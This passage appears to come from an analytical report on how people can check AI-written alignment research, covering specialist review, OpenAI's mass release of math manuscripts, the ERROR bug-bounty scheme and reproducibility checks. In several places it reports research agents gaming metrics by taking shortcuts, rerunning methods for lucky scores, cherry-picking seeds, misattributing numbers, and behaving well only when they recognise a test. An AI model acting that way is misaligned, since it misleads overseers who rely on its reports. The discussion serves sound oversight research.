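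These faults were in which data the agents chose, what they compared their methods with, and how much they concluded from a few failures, so rerunning the code would not have revealed them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs, and the agents had written a script to reproduce all their results. A general reviewer could easily miss such faults, especially without knowing the earlier literature.

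Specialists may be better at ranking faults than at finding them. AI reviewers had already raised many of the original authors' points about the drafts, but they listed the damaging ones alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The original authors knew which objections were fatal to the paper. They also picked out some minor findings that interested them, which a hasty reviewer might have rejected with the rest.

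The experiment included no general reviewers, so the specialists' advantage is an inference. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way, which may have made them less patient with another approach. Both papers were poor enough that less expert readers might also have rejected them. The graders correctly rejected both papers, but with a sample of two, the detection rate could still be as low as 22% at 95% confidence.

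This kind of review is also hard to scale. Grading took days per paper, and the graders' knowledge came from months of work on the same problem. If someone must already have answered a question before they can check the AI's answer, asking the AI saves the developer very little work. Specialists on a neighbouring question would be more realistic reviewers, but nobody has measured how much of the graders' advantage they would keep.

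### What better reviewers would do to the threshold

The table below applies the usefulness threshold. The first two detection rates are approximate and come from the *BMJ* trial, which concerned medical papers. The 0.6 for specialists and all the other inputs are assumptions.

| Reviewers | s | r | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| After a short course | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
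| After a short course, but harsher | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Specialists | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Specialists whose reviews cost more | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

A short course lowers the threshold by less than one percentage point. That gain disappears if trained reviewers reject 16% of correct results instead of 10%. In the *BMJ* trial, the self-taught group recommended rejection 16 percentage points more often than the untrained group. Specialists would lower the threshold by about six points, which is worth having, but an AI system would still need to be right five times out of six.

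The last row shows when specialist review can backfire. Here c is the time a review takes as a fraction of what a correct result is worth, and specialists improve on the baseline only when c is below about 0.4. If a specialist spends three working days on a review, a correct result has to be worth more than about 60 hours of that person's own research. A new way to detect deception would easily be worth that much, but yet another variation on a known training method probably would not.

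### Limits that reviewers share

Konstantinos Voudouris, who helped to review the personas paper, also works on human supervision more generally. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, and they can attend to only so much output. They are also limited in counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened under other conditions) and in checking work beyond their expertise.

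Recruitment eases the shortage of attention, because more people can share the reading, and training should slowly ease the shortage of expertise. The other three problems are harder to solve by hiring. If reviewers tend to trust confident write-ups, additional reviewers will tend to share that bias. Reviewers can agree on exactly what a model did and still disagree about whether it should have refused the user. Reviewers also need counterfactual reasoning to judge whether a test on a small model supports a claim about a large one, and experience with small models may not help much with that.

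Human judgement enters alignment at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, yet researchers have hardly examined its cognitive and social properties. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue for studying the people who make these judgements. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of how to design evaluations that reduce the systematic errors people introduce through limited attention, prior beliefs and flawed reasoning.

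A first study could copy the *BMJ* design, with errors planted in alignment papers and some sound papers included to measure false rejections. Suppose each flawed paper contains one planted error and a review takes four hours at $150 an hour. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, distinguishing a detection rate of 0.6 from one of 0.3 would take about 40 reviews of flawed papers per group and cost about $48,000, plus the cost of reviewing the sound papers. Distinguishing 0.35 from 0.30 would take nearly 1,400 per group and cost about $1.6 million. An inexpensive trial could therefore show whether specialists are worth using, but the effect of a short course may be too small to justify the cost of measuring it.

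### The time it takes and the research it displaces

New reviewers take a year or more to train, and the work they are training to review changes faster. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 in its April study and Opus 4.8 in its August study, by which time Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to repeat their experiment with Opus 5. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) warn that models improve over months but research institutions take years to change. Their groups of coding agents, working on optimisation theory and physical science, produced more within weeks than the two of them could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked so far.

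Some of what reviewers learn will stay useful as models change. A reviewer who can spot hand-picked examples in human work, or sweeping conclusions drawn from a few failed tests, can also spot them in a newer model's work. Knowledge of particular shortcuts will become outdated sooner because agents keep finding new ones, as they did in Anthropic's April study.

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, as AI systems become able to do it. If they are right, anyone who began training at the start of that period would be ready at about the time it ended. The forecasters assume that limited AI capability is holding alignment research back, so research will speed up as the systems become more powerful and more dangerous. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the forecast,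 arguing that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

The Kirgis experiment supports this only in part. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and kept patching weak designs when they could have started again, which looks like a lack of ability that better institutions would not have fixed. But experts needed days to establish how poor the papers were, and existing institutions are not set up to provide that much expert time for hundreds of papers a month. Both views favour training reviewers early. If the critical period is short, reviewers need to be ready before it begins, and if institutions are the bottleneck, waiting for better models will not produce more reviewers.

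Training also takes time from people who can already review. A 12-week MATS cohort takes at least 1,440 hours of mentors' time, at an hour a week for each of its 120 fellows. That is enough time for 360 four-hour reviews. A mentor gets the time back if the fellow goes on to review for years, but has to spend it first. Reviewing then takes time away from research. If specialists spent three days on each of the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study, the reading would take about 19 person-years, most of it on methods that nobody would use. Reading only the top three for each of the ten failures would take 720 hours, or about 18 weeks of one specialist's time.

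## Open publication and scrutiny by the research community

A developer with too few reviewers could publish its AI-generated alignment research and let anyone look for faults. It would release the code, the data and the agents' logs with each write-up, because they expose different problems. The code can reveal a shortcut such as picking the most common answer, and the logs can show that an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

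OpenAI tried something close to open publication with mathematics in October 2026. Mathematics is a favourable case because its claims are precise, computers can check some proofs, and many experts would enjoy finding a mistake. If open publication works poorly there, it will probably work even less well for alignment research.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub. An unreleased AI model had produced most of the material. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts contain claimed progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about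 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors. OpenAI also promised to issue corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

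The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

Outside readers may deserve little of the credit for finding the problems. OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. If OpenAI's account is right, it could have run the audit a week earlier, before publication, and released only 719 manuscripts.

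Outsiders have been slow to work through the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports, citing his interview with New Scientist. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

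Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, and thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

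At least one unchecked proof is already in use. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his research. In late November, more than seven weeks after the release, that proof was still unchecked, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. By the same account, researchers took only about a week to verify an AI-assisted proof of the much more famous Riemann hypothesis.

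In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if it weren't. This would be strong evidence if they had read most of the manuscripts. But suppose they have carefully read one in ten of the roughly 420 without a Lean proof, and that a reader catches 30% of errors. If one in five of those manuscripts were wrong, they would have found only two or three bad ones. The reading and detection rates are assumptions, but the example shows how little the lack of reported errors proves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

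Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Publishing failures would be even more useful in alignment research. If agents try 150 methods and the developer publishes only the best one, readers cannot tell how much of that method's score came from luck.

OpenAI left out other information that readers wanted. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. A proof is right or wrong whatever prompt produced it, so mathematicians can check it without the prompt. But the results of an alignment experiment often depend on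 the exact prompts, data and model, so an outsider could not check the results without them.

### Smaller releases got closer scrutiny

OpenAI announced earlier mathematical results in batches of about ten, and outsiders found important problems in them. In October 2025, one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, immediately replied that the model had only found existing solutions he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

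In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by experts in the relevant fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company said at least five attempts were probably correct but one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Several others were still under review.

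In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. A formal proof cannot show whether a result properly cites earlier work. Over the following days, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported.

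The October release covered 37 times as many problems as the August one. There weren't 37 times as many mathematicians to read it.

### What a formal proof settles

Computers can do part of the reviewing in mathematics, because a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one. Writing such proofs used to take experts a long time, but AI now does much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do the same in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalised a huge theorem about finite groups, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

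If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the accepted axioms, but someone still has to confirm that this is the theorem the authors meant. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this for OpenAI's formal statements four days after the release. A formal proof also cannot show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

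The formal proof may even differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, the chatbot used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so the Lean proof did not confirm the written argument.

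They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different route from the paper.

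Most alignment claims cannot be formally proved, because they concern how a trained model will behave in the world. To prove that a training method makes a model less deceptive, someone would first have to define deception mathematically and describe every situation the model will meet. A narrower theorem is possible, for example that if future conversations come at random from the same source as the test conversations, the true rate of deception is probably close to the measured one. Lean could check the reasoning but not the assumption about future conversations, which is usually the part reviewers doubt, since a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Formal proofs can still help where alignment research is mathematical or where code has to meet an exact specification.

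### Too few readers

Much published research is scrutinised only if people choose to read it, and AI is adding to what they have to read. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, analysed 6,957 submissions from a five-year period with a program that detects AI-written text. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* reports that submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while writing quality fell. The editors rejected most of these submissions, many before outside review. Manuscripts that the program scored very low for AI-written text were the most likely to appear in any journal.

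This does not show that AI made the papers worse, since authors with weaker papers may rely on it more. The editors have more to read either way. If reviewers' total time stays the same, a 42% rise in submissions leaves about 30% less time for each paper. The pool of reviewers is also small. Over the five years, 2,519 people wrote 10,389 reviews, about four each. More than 30% of reviews now involve some AI, and those reviews are harder to read and focus less on data.

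Some platforms have started to limit submissions. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports that arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, recently decided to cap how many each person can submit. A cap pushes authors to choose their best work, which is easier for them than for a stranger. arXiv's cap would not have stopped OpenAI, though, because the company used GitHub.

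Developers could also make their releases easier to navigate. *Slopocalypse*, a critical post on Columbia University's mathematics website, describes scrolling through long lists of OpenAI's papers that turned out to cover only a fraction of the total. An alignment developer could at least put the results it plans to use at the top and briefly explain what each one depends on.

Volunteers can also refuse to help. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. More than 8,000 mathematicians had already signed a statement criticising how the company announced its Navier–Stokes result. Alignment developers would be asking for help from a much smaller group of researchers. MATS took on only 446 fellows in its first four years.

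### What more readers would do to the threshold

The table applies the usefulness threshold to these possibilities. All the inputs are assumptions, and the single-reader detection rate of 0.3 is close to what medical reviewers achieved in the *BMJ* trial.

| Readers | s | r | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| One more reader for one result in ten | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
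| Five more readers for every result | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Five more, counting the cost of their time | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Five more, where one objection is enough to reject | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Five more, where all six miss the same half of the errors | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

If publication brings one more careful reader to one result in ten, the threshold falls only from 0.899 to 0.896. Five more readers for every result would lower it to about 0.61, if all six readers work independently. Each reader misses 70% of errors, so all six would miss a given error only 12% of the time (0.7⁶), and the detection rate would rise to 0.88.

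That figure depends heavily on the readers being independent. Suppose half of the wrong results contain a mistake that nobody in the field knows to look for, and each reader catches 60% of the rest. Each reader still catches 30% overall, but six together catch only 50%, and the threshold falls only to 0.86. Readers who trained in the same programmes, use the same benchmarks and have seen each other's comments are unlikely to be fully independent.

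The 0.61 also does not count the volunteers' time, and it assumes that extra readers do not make the developer reject more good work. If any one of six readers could veto a result, and each independently objected to 10% of the correct ones, the developer would lose 47% of them. In practice the loss should be smaller, because researchers can answer a mistaken objection in public.

Finding five more readers for each of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study would be very hard. At four hours per reader per method, the reading would take 32,020 hours, or about 72 hours from each of those 446 MATS fellows. Covering only the top three methods for each of the ten failures would take a manageable 600 hours. But the developer would have to direct readers to those 30 methods, because people who choose for themselves will tend to pick whatever is famous or close to their own work.

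Readers would also have to finish checking a result before the developer uses it. A mathematician can wait years for a proof to gain acceptance, but an AI company may want to use a promising training method in its next model within weeks. A correction that arrives after the model's release may come too late to prevent harm.

### Reasons to hold work back

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. When a company publishes a training method that works on a commercial model, competitors learn something about how the company builds its products. With safety methods, copying is partly a benefit, since the public gains if a rival's model also deceives people less. But the accompanying code and logs, which outside reviewers need most, could reveal much more than the method itself.

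Publishing other results would help attackers. A study of jailbreaks may include prompts that still work on products people are using. The developer could delay publication until it has fixed the weakness. It could also describe the attack without giving the prompts, but then outsiders could not check how often the attack works.

Publishing a test can also ruin it. Once the questions are online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have memorized the answers. A developer can publish a test after retiring it, but then has to build and check a replacement.

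Sharing work privately with a few outside reviewers avoids some of these problems. OpenAI did this in October with what it says is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians complain that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

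The arrangement makes more sense for alignment research, where publishing some of the material could do real damage. It also guarantees that someone will read the work, which posting it online does not. The developer can choose people who know the question well, hold them to confidentiality and pay them for their time. But reviewers picked by the developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, and nobody else can check their verdict. An outside body could appoint the reviewers instead, and the developer could agree in advance to publish their reports, including any objections, even if the work itself stays private.

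## Paying people to find errors

A developer that hires outside reviewers can pay them for their time, for the errors they find, or for both. Companies such as Microsoft and Google already run "bug bounties", which pay hackers for reporting security holes. In February 2024, psychologists at the University of Bern began ERROR, a similar scheme for published research.

Malte Elson, who leads it, thinks science relies too much on luck to find its mistakes. His example in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) is a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that promoted austerity in Europe. Three years later, a PhD student tried to replicate it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion. If the student had chosen a different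 paper, the error might have gone unnoticed.

### ERROR's rules

The ERROR team chooses which papers to check. It looks for psychology papers published since January 2015 that researchers still cite often, because errors in those papers can mislead the most people. Authors cannot nominate their own papers or pick their reviewers.

The team then asks the authors for permission. It needs their help because the data and code are often not public. In a letter that Gelman (2025) published in *The ERROR project*, Elson says that asking for consent also makes the project easier for other researchers to tolerate.

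Reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,160 at the 2024 exchange rate) for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on the severity of any errors they find. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

Both sides therefore have a financial stake in how serious an error is. According to the project's own description (University of Bern, *ERROR*), a single recommender from the ERROR team reads the reviewer's report and the authors' response, then decides whether the errors affect a core conclusion. ERROR publishes the report, the response and the decision. Having the team decide is fairer than leaving it to the reviewer or the authors, but the team also has a stake in the outcome, because it pays the bonuses and its project seems more useful when it finds big errors.

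### What the reviewers found

The first review, in May 2024, covered a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to measure people's ability to hold back a response. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University found a coding mistake in one figure, relevant studies that Wessel had missed, and numbers he had copied incorrectly. None of these changed the results. Poldrack had checked only a tenth of the studies that Wessel's paper summarised, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel's trainees then rechecked all of them, found more mistakes and introduced some new ones. The journal's editor saw no need for a correction. Wessel later used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one error.

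A later review found a much more serious problem. Hehman and colleagues had reported in 2018 that police killed disproportionately many Black people in regions where White residents showed more implicit racial prejudice. They had measured the disproportion by subtracting Black people's share of the population from their share of police killings, which does not properly adjust for the size of the Black population. Suppose that in every region, Black people's share of police killings is twice their share of the population. The difference would be 5 percentage points where they make up 5% of residents and 30 points where they make up 30%, although the disproportion is the same.

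With a better adjustment, the link to racial prejudice was no longer statistically significant, though a link to stereotypes about Black people and weapons remained. In *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the recommender called this a major error affecting a core conclusion and advised the authors to seek a correction. ERROR can only give advice, because a paper's authors and the journal decide whether to correct it.

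Two other reviews found only minor errors. One, described in *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, checked a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. The reviewer found small slips, such as 38 predictors where there should have been 40, and thought some performance estimates were too optimistic. The recommender explains that the conclusions held because the authors had also tested their models on an independent sample. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* describes the other review, in which the reviewer repaired code that no longer ran and reproduced the main results. The authors promised to publish the working code and cleaned data.

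ERROR planned about 100 reviews in four years. By July 2025, after 17 months, it had published four, while an even pace would have produced about 35. One of the four found a major error. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share with major errors runs from under 1% to 81%. The authors had also all agreed to be checked, and careful researchers may be more willing to agree.

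These results do not give a detection rate (s) for the usefulness threshold, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. The *BMJ* trial could measure that rate because its researchers had planted the errors.

### Too few authors and too few reviewers

By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review of only 17. At that rate, it would have to select nearly 800 papers to complete 100 reviews. Most authors never replied. Others had lost their data or could not legally share it.

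An AI developer would not have this problem with its own agents' work, because it already has the code, data and logs and can consent to as many reviews as it likes. An AI agent also has no academic reputation to protect.

Finding reviewers would still be hard. ERROR needs people with the right technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors. Ian Hussey, one of its leaders, told Nature that reviewers may need more technical knowledge than the authors. Many suitable reviewers are PhD students or postdocs, who risk their careers by criticising senior researchers. In alignment, junior reviewers may also hope to work for the company whose results they are checking. Many of Anthropic's past fellows, for example, have gone on to work there.

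Asking for corrections without paying for them may produce very few. Ruben Arslan, another of ERROR's leaders, once put up an anonymous form for reporting mistakes in his own work. He recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that he received one submission, a good one that led to a published correction. He now offers a bounty.

### Whether the money is enough

Suppose a review takes 20 hours and the reviewer values an hour at 80 francs. The review then costs the reviewer 1,600 francs in lost time. If ERROR pays the full 1,000-franc fee and the reviewer has a 30% chance of a 1,000-franc bonus, the expected payment is

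1,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,300 francs

The reviewer loses 300 francs on average. All these figures are assumptions except the 1,000-franc fee. A 30% chance of the maximum bonus would raise the expected payment to 1,750 francs and make the review worthwhile, but the reviewer earns that bonus only by finding a severe error.

The same fee is worth more to someone on a lower salary. Wessel suggested that a postdoc earning $58,000 a year might well look for errors in a paper for $1,000. That is about 36 hours' pay, assuming a 40-hour week. Experienced alignment researchers would want more. Those in Anthropic's August study earned $150 an hour, so 20 hours of their time would cost $3,000.

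The bonus also affects how hard a reviewer looks. Once the fee is certain, another hour of work at 80 francs an hour is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a 1,000-franc bonus by at least 8 percentage points, or the chance of a 2,500-franc bonus by at least 3.2 points. A small bonus may therefore encourage reviewers to stop as soon as they have done enough to collect the fee.

If reviewers received no fee and were paid only for finding errors, the bounty would have to be about 5,300 francs to cover a reviewer's time, given the same 30% chance of success. Reviewers would also avoid papers that looked sound, even though a developer needs someone to examine those papers carefully before relying on them.

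ERROR's total budget of 250,000 francs would pay for at most 250 checks at the full base fee, with nothing left for bonuses, payments to authors or running costs. If every reviewer also earned the maximum bonus and every author received 250 francs, the budget would cover only 66 checks. Checking only the top three methods for each of the ten failures in Anthropic's August study would cost $90,000 at $3,000 per check.

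### Floods of AI-written reports

Software bounties are usually open to anyone, and AI has made it very easy to write a plausible report of a fault that does not exist. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. He ended curl's bounty in January 2026 after such reports had taken up too much of his small team's time.

An alignment bounty could easily attract the same kind of report. Suppose it pays $1,000 for a real error, a report costs $1 to generate, and one AI-written report in a hundred is right. The sender earns $10 per report on average, for a profit of $9, and so gains by sending as many as possible. If an expert paid $150 an hour needs an hour to judge each report, the developer spends $15,000 on judging for every real error, on top of the bounty.

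If everyone had to put down a $50 deposit and lost it when their report was wrong, the same sender would go from making a profit to losing about $40 per report. A careful reviewer who is right 70% of the time would lose only $15 per report in deposits on average, compared with an expected $700 in bounties. But reviewers would have to trust the judge, and alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as an error. The judge could return the deposit for any serious objection, even if it turns out to be wrong.

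The developer could also let reviewers who have found several confirmed errors skip the deposit. This saves time but makes it harder for newcomers to start.

The best protection is to require proof. Someone who reports a security hole can often supply an input that triggers it, and the company can run it in minutes. A reviewer who suspects that test questions leaked into an alignment method's training data could supply a script that removes them and shows that the score falls. The judge would not need to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the script, which matters because automated error finders can also be right. But no script can prove that a conclusion is too broad. When Viet Nguyen objected that an AI agent had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, only someone who knew the field could judge whether he was right.

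ERROR avoids floods of submissions by choosing both the papers and the reviewers, which makes it closer to a paid commission than an open bounty. An alignment developer could commission reviews of the results it plans to use and offer an open bounty, with deposits, for any errors the reviewers miss.

### Designing an alignment bounty

The developer would first have to state what it is claiming. In Anthropic's April study, one agent scored well by picking the most common answer and ignoring the weak teacher. A reviewer could have collected a bounty by disproving a claim that the student learned from the weak teacher, but not if the developer had claimed only that the method reached a certain score, because the score was real. To make the claim useful, the developer would also have to state which models the method should work on, in which situations, and how much loss of other abilities is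 acceptable.

Reviewers would need the code, data, trained models and logs, including records of failed attempts. For sensitive work, the developer could give them access under a confidentiality agreement.

The judge should be independent of the developer, which may not want to admit a mistake that delays a product. The developer could pay the bounty money to an outside body in advance and let that body choose the judge. The developer should also agree to publish the verdict, even when it has to keep some details private.

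Independence also matters because people could plant errors to collect the bounty. A commenter on Gelman's post asked whether authors could do this by telling a friend about the mistakes and splitting the money. Elson replied that hiding an error in the hope that the paper would become influential was a bad way to earn a few thousand francs. But an AI agent can produce a flawed result in hours, and a developer may want it checked the same week, so the wait for a payout could be much shorter. An alignment bounty would have to exclude anyone who ran the agents or could influence their work.

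The payment for finding an error should depend on how much relies on the result. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, includes grants for later research built on flawed work among the costs to weigh when deciding whether to pay for error detection. The equivalent in alignment would be a model trained with a faulty method, or released because of a faulty safety test.

The usefulness threshold gives a rough way to set the price. Suppose 90% of results are right and a paid check catches 70% of errors instead of the baseline 30%, so it catches four more wrong results per hundred. If each would have done 10 units of damage, the paid check is worth up to 0.4 units more per result. For a claim that a system is safe, where an error might do 100 units of damage, it is worth up to 4 units more. The developer should fix the price before the review starts, so that it cannot play down the result's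 importance once someone finds an error.

### The effect on the threshold

The table shows what a paid check might do. Every input is an assumption, including the 70% detection rate, which is more than twice the rate reviewers achieved in the *BMJ* trial.

| Check | s | r | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline review | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Paid check | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
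| Paid check with a judge who upholds too many objections | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Paid check at twice the cost | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

A cost of 0.3 corresponds to a $3,000 review of a result worth $10,000 to the developer. If the result were worth less than about $6,000, the baseline review would be a better choice.

The 0.85 threshold applies only to results that someone has paid to check. If the developer pays for checks on a random tenth of its results and uses the rest after an ordinary review, the threshold for the whole programme stays at about 0.90. The developer would do better to decide which results it wants to use and pay for checks on only those.

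Bounties also become less attractive as AI research improves. If 95% of results are right and reviewers catch 70% of fatal errors, a reviewer has a 3.5% chance of finding one. A 1,000-franc bonus for fatal errors would add 35 francs to the expected payment. The bonus would have to be about 17,000 francs to make up the 600 francs that the base fee doesn't cover in the earlier example.

The developer could make the reward depend less on luck by planting a fatal error in one of every five papers it sends out. The chance of a bonus would rise to about 17%, so a bonus of about 3,600 francs would be enough. Bonuses would still average 600 francs per review, and a fifth of the reviews would go to papers that nobody intends to use. But the developer could measure what share of the planted errors its reviewers found, and use that figure in place of the assumed 70%.

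## Requiring that AI research can be reproduced

Before paying anyone to look for subtle faults in an AI agent's paper, a developer can check whether its results can be reproduced, or replicated. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that different fields use the two words inconsistently. They can mean rerunning the original code, reimplementing the method from its written description, or testing whether the finding holds on new data or models.

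### What each kind of check can expose

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method cut a model's rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 25%. Someone then reruns the agent's own code on the same data and compares the output with the paper. A mismatch may mean that the agent made up the number, copied it from a different experiment, or left a step out of the code.

Rerunning an experiment can also reveal that a result was luck, as long as the person changes the random seed, a number that sets the random choices in a training run. Suppose a useless method's measured gain varies around zero, typically by about 3 points from seed to seed. An agent that tries 20 seeds and reports the best will show a gain of 5 or 6 points on average. Five reruns with new seeds would average close to zero, give or take about 1.3 points. Reusing the agent's reported seed would reproduce the lucky score.

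Buggy code also gives the same wrong answer every time it runs. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that AI-written code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. Reimplementing the method catches more of these bugs, because a second researcher who writes new code from the paper is unlikely to make the same mistake. It also exposes undisclosed steps. If the agent dropped the hardest training examples, the new version will probably score lower. But the second researcher may have made a mistake too, so a failed reimplementation does not show which version is wrong. Reimplementation also won't reveal that test questions leaked into the training data, because both versions will score too high.

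Replicating the finding on new questions or a different model can expose that kind of overfitting, but only if the new material is different enough, as Anthropic's held-out tests were meant to be. None of the three checks helps if the measure does not track alignment, for example because a model that has learned to recognise deception tests can score well on them every time.

Research agents often report real numbers for the wrong result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number accepted almost all of them. A rerun therefore has to trace each number to the result it is meant to describe. The study's stricter checker did this, but it often failed to trace numbers that people could trace,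 so a number that fails the check needs a second look but may still be correct.

Some mismatches between a paper and its code are visible without running the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) gives the example of a paper that names a dataset while its code generates artificial data or uses only a small part of the real dataset. Exaggerated performance usually shows up only when someone runs the code.

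### How often results have come out again

The older figures for human research are poor. For a 2018 study, researchers picked 204 *Science* papers at random, asked the authors for their data and code, and could reproduce the results of only 26%, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a study in which a researcher tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. Large replication projects confirmed 36% of the published findings they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

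These percentages measure different things, and none measures how many papers were right. A *Science* paper could fail because its authors never sent the code, and a machine-learning paper could fail because the text left out a setting.

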